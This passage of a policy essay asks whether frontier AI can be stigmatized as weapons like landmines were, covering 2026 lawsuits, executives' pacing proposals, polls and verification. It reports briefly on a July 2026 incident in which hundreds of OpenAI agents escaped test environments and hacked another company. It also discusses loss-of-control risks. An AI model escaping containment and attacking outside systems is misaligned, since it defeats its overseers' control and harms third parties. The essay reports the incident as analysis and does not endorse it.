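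The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they also told the court they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. They probably included this claim because private plaintiffs can use the law only if they have lost money or property. No court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

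Much of the plaintiffs' case consists of warnings from the companies themselves, admissions of a kind that opponents of landmines never had from manufacturers. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Musk, who compared AI to "summoning the demon", and Amodei, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

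However, the admissions suggest that building AI is not yet disgraceful, because people who fear disgrace do not usually volunteer the accusation, let alone joke about it. Sam Altman remarked in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, and he then built OpenAI, where he is chief executive.

The plaintiffs could point to a real incident, an advantage the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lacked at its launch. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from their test environments and hacked another company. Amodei took this seriously enough to change his mind about the pace of AI, but he acknowledged that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. The incident therefore made loss of control more believable, but it gave campaigners no victims to cite.

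The four appeals differ in how much they would have required of anyone at the time:

| Appeal | What would stop | Who would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | All AI labs |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Whatever governments agree is too dangerous | Nobody until governments agree |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence, until it is safe and the public accepts it | Anyone trying to build it |
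| Lawsuit, November 2026 | Building or deploying more capable systems, and AI-run research into them | Five named developers |

In Adler-Nissen's account, imposing a stigma starts with labeling an actor, and of these four only the lawsuit labels one.

### Executives who want to slow down

Some of the AI CEOs accused by campaigners had by then adopted part of their argument. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published a call to slow the improvement of AI models. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

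Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted a law with speed limits that would keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

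In Adler-Nissen's terms, this is another rejection of the stigma. Amodei agrees that building AI recklessly is wrong and presents Anthropic as the company that builds it carefully. If the public accepts that distinction, it will stigmatize careless developers, and careful ones may gain standing. Campaigners who want nobody to build superintelligence would then have lost the argument, even if every company became safer.

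Critics doubted Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Amodei had a partial answer. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese developers will overtake them. But his first step, the evaluators, did not depend on anyone else, and Anthropic had begun working with them by November.

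Slowing down together also carries a legal risk. On September 18, a group of plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for allegedly agreeing to slow down, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs said the alleged agreement broke antitrust law and would give paying subscribers less for their money. The same four developers also faced a lawsuit for not stopping, filed within two months of this one.

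### What Americans tell pollsters

Between September 24 and 28, 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent chose "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slowly", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast", although Donald Trump opposed slowing down.

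People can think AI is moving too fast without thinking it is shameful to build. They also have different reasons for wanting it to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. A law that protected truck drivers might satisfy him without affecting the race to superintelligence.

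An earlier poll, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, came closer to the campaigners' demand. A reader quoted the results in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the institute's statement. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The match with AP-NORC's figure is a coincidence, since the questions were different. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and the wording probably helped its case. Few people will say they want something built before it is safe, and "unregulated" makes the status quo sound worse than "competitive" would.

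Neither poll tested whether people would still support slowing down after hearing about the possible downsides. AP-NORC did ask how important various goals should be to the government. About eight in ten people said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. Most said the same about economic growth, about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This ranking is encouraging for the campaigners, but respondents could rate every goal as important without having to choose between them.

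In Gallup's 2025 survey, support for AI-enabled weapons rose by 14 points when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. If mentioning China shifted opinion on the pace of AI as much, the share who find it too fast would fall from 64 to 50 per cent. The real effect could be smaller, because AI already affects people's jobs and children in a way that weapons do not. It could also be larger, because consumers would have to give something up if AI slowed down, but not if weapons were banned. An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply by asking one group the AP-NORC question and another the same question after a sentence about Chinese progress.

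### Prestige

Governments meanwhile treat frontier AI as an achievement. On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted the leaders of the big technology companies at the White House. Basu (2026) summarized Trump's terms to them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

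Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Less than a year after tens of thousands of people signed a demand to prohibit superintelligence, he made the word an official name for something to be proud of. Companies use it the same way. Musk's AI business, which Berkowitz called SpaceXAI in September, was SpaceX Super Intelligence by the time the nonprofits sued it in November, whereas no arms company has renamed itself after killer robots. Adopting the word looks like what Adler-Nissen calls reversing a stigma, though Trump and Musk may simply have liked how it sounded. Either way, they expected it to impress people.

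Other governments have shown their ambition in more conventional ways. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That same year the United Arab Emirates became the first country to appoint a minister for AI, and in May 2025, during a visit by Trump, it announced a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, the European Commission presented a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. The summit series had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, but France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

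Money alone is weak evidence of prestige, because tobacco companies also make a lot of it. But the sums at stake explain why governments compete for AI companies. Karpf notes that Anthropic has described a potential market of $30 trillion. In January, Amodei wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very difficult to restrain (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a moment of doubt like that of the American executives. But at the 2023 summit in Britain, China and other governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control". China's leaders could believe these warnings and still want their own companies to be first, as Amodei apparently does.

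American politicians have also begun to see an advantage in restraining the industry. Before the November elections, Berkowitz wrote that legislators had suddenly realized there were "points to be won by cracking down". Democrats then won back control of Congress, and Swenson reports that they stress the need to regulate AI, which Congress had not yet done. If candidates come to see closeness to AI companies as a liability, the companies will have lost some standing. One election is not enough to show that this has happened, and some of the discontent was about data centers, which Ortutay and Sanders describe as a prominent issue in major races.

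### Whether frontier AI carries a stigma

Of the four signs of stigma, only excuses are clearly present. Amodei writes that people in his field faced a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and he defends his answer at length. He argues that if responsible companies do not build AI, humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian states build it first. Makers of ordinary software do not need to justify their existence this way. But concealment, the other half of this sign, is missing, since the companies announce each stronger model as an achievement and compete to have the best one.

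Developers have so far faced few penalties for building frontier AI as such. The nonprofits' lawsuit could change that if they win, but by early December it had brought the companies little more than legal fees and bad publicity. Investors, customers and governments still seek out the developers. The heaviest penalty that an American AI company suffered in 2026 was the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which was a response to Anthropic's restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude.

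AI companies have voluntarily changed some of their conduct. No law required Anthropic to let in outside evaluators, and Trump's accord encourages other companies to take similar steps even though his administration has resisted regulation. The United States similarly showed restraint on landmines without joining the treaty, but it stopped making new mines for a time. The AI companies are still building stronger models, though they have changed how they supervise that work.

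The best evidence of stigma would be a leading developer giving up a more capable model that it could have built, and none has done so. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he also says that being ahead makes the company's example more influential. Altman came closest in September, when he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though he was postponing a share sale rather than a model.

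## What the cases share and what they predict for frontier AI

The four signs of stigma appear very unevenly across the seven cases:

| Case | Excuses or concealment | Costs for makers or users | Restraint without a treaty obligation | A useful capability given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Iraq hid its use, then pleaded self-defense | Recent users were mostly outcasts already | American officers got no money for gas decades before ratification | Yes, on the Pacific islands |
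| Nuclear weapons | No use since 1945 to excuse | Untested | No nuclear-armed state has used one since 1945 | Disputed |
| Antipersonnel mines | The United States explained why it needed them in Korea | Few for the five states that left the treaty | The United States gave none to anyone until 2024 | By most members, though five took it back |
| Cluster munitions | An American admiral condemned Iran's | Textron stopped production and many investors stayed away | Little | By most members, though Lithuania took it back |
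| Blinding lasers | Little to excuse | None known | Little to test it | No, armies kept the useful lasers |
| Autonomous weapons | Turkish denials in 2021, boasts by 2026 | None known | Ukraine requires a person to verify targets | None known |
| Frontier AI | Many excuses, no concealment | Lawsuits, but investors and customers remain | Some companies admit outside evaluators | No |

Excuses are the most common sign of stigma and the easiest to produce. By this measure, users of gas became more ashamed between the First World War and the 1980s, while the maker of the Kargu became less ashamed within five years. Frontier developers are harder to place, because the same executives publish warnings about their work and celebrate each new model.

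Hardly anyone has given up something they badly wanted. The Pacific islands are the clearest example, followed by the members of the landmine treaty, though five of them wanted mines back once they feared an invasion. Almost as few have suffered for defying a stigma. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) write that the cluster munitions treaty imposed "real reputational costs" on users, but note that Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapon openly. Textron is better evidence that stigma can do harm, but it was a manufacturer, not a state. None of the seven cases offers a clear example of shame keeping a state from a weapon it thought it needed to survive.

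### Aguirre's dry run

In 2020 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called governing autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Both problems, he argued, involve a race in which everyone fears coming second, as well as secrecy, unclear responsibility and machines that their owners cannot fully predict. In both, the danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. Governing either would take cooperation between rival military powers, and Aguirre doubted that this would emerge without earlier practice once AGI was close. Bodies such as the OECD were already working on AI, but they left out military questions to make agreement easier, so governments got no practice with the hardest disputes.

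Aguirre also thought the rehearsal could succeed, because most AI researchers opposed autonomous weapons, the public disliked them, and no strong lobby was pushing for them. He therefore saw a ban as the "easiest possible opportunity" to get military powers to coordinate. He wanted only a partial ban. His main concern was weapons that kill people, and he would probably have allowed automated defenses against missiles.

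Readers criticised both parts of the argument. One thought it at least 30 per cent likely that the first powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, in which case treaties on warfare might be the wrong tool. Aguirre agreed that the weapons work would then matter less and civilian bodies more, but he wanted to prepare for several possibilities. So far the critic looks right about where frontier AI comes from, since the best models are commercial products and armies buy access to them. The thirteen years of talks about weapons were not designed to regulate companies' training runs and have produced no method for doing so.

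Another worry was that a badly designed ban would lose AI safety advocates the trust they would need later. Aguirre doubted this and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) partly supports him, finding that arms control builds on earlier successes, as the cluster munitions ban did on the landmine ban. But this finding covers only successes, so it would not apply if the first attempt failed.

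The most damaging reply came from a critic who granted that AI weapons looked like a fairly easy subject for agreement in 2020, but predicted that agreement would get harder in proportion to their usefulness in battle. The critic also doubted that they had ever been the easiest subject, because arms companies could start lobbying for them, and suggested that agreement on civilian AI or supercomputing would be easier. Aguirre answered that an agreement on something armies do not care about would prove little. That is fair, but any such test case has to matter enough to armies for an agreement to be instructive, and not so much that they refuse. Autonomous weapons may have met both conditions in 2020, but after three or four years of jamming in Ukraine, they probably no longer met the second.

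Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, made a more general objection after the founders' letter of 2017. He wrote that the research on arms control is mixed at best, and that arms control seems to work only for weapons that are not vital to national security. He also expected AGI to have so many uses that keeping it out of one or two would make little difference. Bogosian disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the US Army, but events since then have mostly supported his point about arms control.

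Aguirre and his critics also disagreed about precedents. He thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better model than the landmine treaty, and credited it with preventing an arms race. Wan and colleagues treat the convention as a warning because it has no inspectors. They write that the same major powers that blocked an inspection protocol in 2001 are now resisting rules on autonomous weapons. They warn that if military AI goes the same way, "every state gives itself an A+". Their argument is stronger than Aguirre's, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program for years after joining the convention.

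### What follows if the easy case failed

If governments cannot agree on an easy case, harder ones look worse. How much worse depends on how easy the case really was. Take someone who gives even odds that the major powers are capable of agreeing to limit a useful kind of AI. Suppose also that powers incapable of this would still have produced a weapons treaty 5 per cent of the time, more or less by luck. Bayes' rule then gives the following:

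| | Chance of a treaty by now, if the powers are capable | Belief that they are capable, after no treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The case was easy | 70% | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95) = 24% |
| The case was hard | 20% | 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 46% |

The percentages are invented, but they show how much the assumption about the case's difficulty matters. Failure halves this person's confidence if the case was easy and barely changes it if the case was hard.

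If Aguirre's critics were right that weapons would be hard to regulate, the outcome in Geneva is weak evidence about frontier AI. It is more discouraging if weapons were the easy case, as Aguirre thought.

Autonomous weapons were a fairly easy case politically, since researchers, the public and most governments were on the Campaign's side, and before 2022 few armies depended on such weapons. The substance was hard, because nobody could draw a clear line around the weapons or check what their software did, and Russia had a veto over the talks. Frontier AI differs on nearly all of these points, making it an easier case in some ways and a harder one in others, so a single scale from easy to hard is too crude.

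### Four cases side by side

Lamberth and Scharre explain why arms control succeeds or fails by how much governments want it and whether restraint is feasible. How much governments want it depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible it seems. Restraint is feasible when the rule is clear and states can keep it and check on each other, and it is easier when fewer states need to join. Stigma works mainly by making a weapon seem more horrible, but this may achieve little by itself. In their main example, governments outlawed gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective politically.

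| Feature | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Yes, a recognizable object | Yes, a laser built to blind | No, a function of many weapons | Partly: computing power has a number, danger does not |
| Value to the holder | Moderate | Small | Large and growing | Very large, military and civilian |
| Visible victims | Many | Hardly any, but easy to imagine | Few, and hard to attribute | None yet from loss of control |
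| Producers | Many countries | Few | Many companies and armies | A few leading companies |
| Ability to verify | Reports on stockpiles, no required inspections | No inspections | Very poor | Good for large data centers, poor for research |
| Leading states | Canada | Sweden, later the United States | Austria, Brazil and others, without a major military power | None comparable |
| Prestige | Low | Low | Rising | Very high |

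The two bans differ most clearly from the other two cases in how valuable the weapons were to their holders. Simmons-Edler and colleagues told a machine-learning conference that weapons that get banned tend to be "both inhumane and not very effective", and that autonomous weapons are not innately inhumane or ineffective. But four cases cannot prove that value is decisive, because other features separate the bans from the other cases almost as well. Both bans also drew a clear line around what was prohibited, covered weapons with little prestige, and had a capable government leading the effort.

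The laser ban passed with almost no visible victims, so they are evidently not necessary for a ban. They may not be sufficient either. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab, killing 168 people by Iran's count, including over 110 children. Wan and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation that found that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had probably used old data that listed the school as a military compound. The Campaign never had victims like these. But the missile did not choose its own target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike, and neither would a limit on training frontier models.

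Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans hold up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This counts against a general requirement of human control, which the Campaign adopted partly because a ban was hard to define. Frontier AI could have a simple rule, such as a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. But people would find it difficult to feel revulsion at a training run because it used more than a set amount of computing power.

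Accidents could also break such a rule. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. A limit on capabilities would be easier to break by accident than a limit on chips, because a developer can measure its computing power in advance but can't be sure how capable a new model will be.

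### Nuclear arms control as a model

Many scholars of AI and arms control have looked to nuclear weapons for lessons. *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) draws three: established norms can slow the spread of a weapon, organized groups of experts can get arms control started, and promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. The third lesson draws on research into "normal accidents", failures that occur in complicated systems even when the operators do their jobs properly. It challenges the Campaign's central demand more directly than any government has, because it implies that an attentive, well-trained person could be formally in control and still fail to prevent a disaster.

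Maas was more hopeful about norms, but *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a later book of his, reports that he acknowledges the vast majority of global norm-making on AI is non-binding. That matters less if Lamberth and Scharre are right that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it works. They think states usually comply because they fear retaliation in kind, and they cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

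*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also uses the nuclear case as its main model, partly because the stakes are comparable and partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The second reason makes the analogy convenient, but not necessarily correct.

Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions relied on many smaller states to shame the powerful ones. Nuclear arms control relied mostly on two rivals who counted each other's missiles, and neither had to consider them disgraceful. Frontier AI looks more like the nuclear case because its leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. If that comparison holds, governments might limit frontier AI without stigmatizing it.

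The record of inspections is less encouraging than the analogy suggests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for other weapons since the Second World War. One of the two, the Chemical Weapons Convention, lets members demand inspections of states they suspect of cheating, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no such inspection had ever taken place. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026.

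Such counts depend on definitions. Wan and colleagues include the SALT agreements of the 1970s in the great age of independent inspection, whereas Lamberth and Scharre write that each side used its own intelligence to check compliance with SALT. But the decline since the 1990s is too large to be only a matter of definition. Wan and colleagues attribute it to politics, because verification has required rivals to trust each other when both felt very vulnerable.

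### The pessimists' case

Pessimists can argue that the forces that defeated the Campaign are all stronger for frontier AI. Autonomous weapons give an army an advantage in battle, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". It compares the only country to have superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A government that believes this would see a ban on superintelligence as giving up every future weapon.

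AI's civilian benefits also make it harder to stigmatize. Countries gave up no civilian benefits when they renounced landmines, but a country that stopped developing AI would give up medical research and economic growth as well as weapons. In *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed*, an online discussion of past backlashes, a sceptic predicted that AI's short-term benefits would be too great for even a large backlash to lead to coordinated action. An industry can also thrive despite a weak stigma, as pornography has, and AI is worth far more and is far more respectable.

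*The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that governments have rarely hurried to control information technologies with both civilian and military uses. These technologies do intangible harm, their uses are many and ambiguous, and controlling them might mean giving up a national advantage. "Why would AGI be an exception?" it asks. Prestige gives leaders another reason to resist controls. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper that favors a moratorium, reports that opponents like to cite Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

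This is a strong argument, and the experience with autonomous weapons fits it well. It rests on the assumption that whoever builds the technology will benefit from it. A landmine or a drone does roughly what its owner wants, but many of the people building frontier AI are unsure that a superintelligence would.

### The optimists' case

Optimists begin with that uncertainty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. Suppose, for example, that a government values winning the race at 1, losing control of superintelligence at −10, and a moratorium at 0. If it thinks the chance of losing control is 25 per cent, roughly Amodei's figure for things going very badly, then building superintelligence is worth 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75, and it would prefer a moratorium. If it thinks the chance is 5 per cent, the value is 0.95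 − 0.5 = +0.45, and it would go ahead. It would be indifferent at one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

The calculation changes if the rival builds superintelligence anyway, because a government that stays out would then face much the same danger and also lose the race. Fear therefore makes mutual restraint attractive, but only if each side can tell that the other has stopped. The leaders themselves also have to be afraid, and Trump's enthusiasm in September suggests that he either puts the risk well below 9 per cent or does not think in these terms.

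Lamberth and Scharre cite the popes' ban on the crossbow and early limits on firearms as precedents, and attribute them to leaders' fear of losing power. But the crossbow ban was widely ignored.

Frontier AI is also easier to monitor than autonomous weapons. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, and few companies can afford them. The computing power used for such models grew ten billionfold from 2010 to 2022, according to Lamberth and Scharre. A few countries control the equipment for making the chips, which allowed the United States to restrict China's supply in October 2022. Autonomous weapons need only small onboard processors, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues reject hardware limits for them for that reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that several imperfect verification methods could work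 well together, and that having them ready might encourage governments to reach an agreement. It also warns that these methods need substantial political will and an early start.

Counting chips would not be enough for long, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach the same result on one standard test of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a model that takes 16,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in three years, and a cap would have to fall just as fast to have the same effect. Finished models are also much harder to contain than the data centers that train them, since anyone can copy a leaked model.

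*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might check a ban on certain research. Such a ban could cover methods of training a model across many sites, which would make chips harder to monitor. Verification is weakest for research because inspectors cannot see and count ideas as they can machines. Stigma could be more useful for restricting research than for restricting anything else in frontier AI, because it might lead scientists to refuse the work or report colleagues who did it.

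Max Tegmark believes human cloning is a precedent for stigmatizing a technology. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said cloning could have been very profitable but "got super stigmatized and eventually banned". It is the best example for those who are optimistic about stigmatizing AI, because scientists themselves turned against the research early. They were debating it in the 1970s, well before Dolly the sheep became the first mammal cloned from an adult cell in 1996.

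The parallel with cloning is incomplete, though. A commenter on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an essay that shares Tegmark's hope, pointed out that the gains from cloning were very uncertain and the technology specialized, while every part of the economy needs computing. "Doing AI" is also a much vaguer category than using human stem cells. Another commenter replied that the immense upside of AGI is a speculative, "faith-based" claim. It may be, but investors and governments are acting on it, which they never did with claims about cloning.

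Even a well-designed pause might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that learns partly from the leader. Each joins voluntarily, pays for monitoring and can respond if the other cheats. The pause is sustainable as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains by cooperating. But as computing power grows, a secret project would need less time to catch up with the paused frontier, leaving the other side less time to react. In the paper's worked example, the pause is sustainable through month 18.9. Verified safety research that both sides carry out in step extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

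The exact number of months depends on Gan's assumptions, but the estimates suggest that diplomacy at the pace of the CCW would be too slow for a pause, since the CCW's latest mandate alone runs for two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with modest steps to build confidence and transparency, because the will for a full agreement does not yet exist. Members could eventually sanction violators or act to disrupt their projects. The paper acknowledges that secret state programs and countries outside the agreement could defeat it.

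A crisis might create the missing political will. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* observes that governments sometimes take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis. In 1946, after the world had seen the destruction of Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, though the Soviet Union would not accept its terms. But the compilation warns that future technologies may not do such visible harm until it is too late to govern them.

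Most of the optimists' argument is about verification and fear, and would hold even if nobody thought building AI was shameful. Governments could therefore limit frontier AI, as the optimists predict, without the stigma they also predict.

### How much one campaign can predict

The Campaign's experience may also not predict much. It is a single campaign, it isn't over, and too much happened at once to say what held it back. Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States changed governments, and the talks took place under a rule that let any one country block an agreement. With a majority vote, or without the invasion, the same campaign with the same slogan might have won a treaty, and people would now be citing it as proof that AI can be governed.

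Thirteen years is also short by historical standards. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings among the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, most of them with modest results. In 1917, eighteen years after the Hague conference banned gas shells, that ban would have looked like a complete failure, but by 1945 it looked like the start of a taboo.

Tegmark complained to ABC News in November that states discussing autonomous weapons had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", but he still believes that superintelligence can be stigmatized as human cloning was. These views are consistent if the two technologies differ as much as he thinks.

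The small number of cases is a good reason for both sides not to be confident, but it could also be used to explain away almost any result. The Campaign's experience is at least evidence about specific mechanisms. It showed, for example, that a government can face public disapproval for years without suffering any consequences, and there is no obvious reason why this would be true only of weapons. The comparison with gas is also less reassuring if frontier AI advances as fast as its developers expect, because there would not be forty years for a norm to recover from a bad start.

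### What each side should expect by 2028

Few of these writers set dates, but their arguments imply different expectations for the end of 2028, when the expert group should have finished its work:

| | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | A non-binding text or none | Voluntary promises, no limit on training, and new models still a source of pride | A limit that the United States and China accept and can check |
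| Optimists | Possibly the same | Some joint monitoring of chips or data centers, and a leading developer that gives up a model it could have built | A frightening accident that leads to no limits |
| Those who think one campaign predicts little | Anything from a declaration to a treaty outside the CCW | An outcome that depends on accidents and elections more than on precedent | Negotiators who copy the weapons talks, or give up because of them |

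A non-binding text on autonomous weapons in 2028 would hardly help decide between these views, because pessimists predict it and most optimists could accept it without changing their minds. By then the text may also matter less to armies. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, warns in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that the negotiations risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". A treaty that Russia or the United States joined would surprise pessimists, particularly if it restricted weapons those countries already used.

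A serious accident would be the most informative event for frontier AI. Pessimists expect governments to respond by promising more safety and building faster, to avoid depending on anyone else's models, while optimists expect leaders who feel personally threatened to look for a deal. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a mild test of these predictions. Within months it had led several executives to call for slower progress and the White House to announce a voluntary accord. This response was a little more than pessimists would have predicted but much less than optimists need to support their view.
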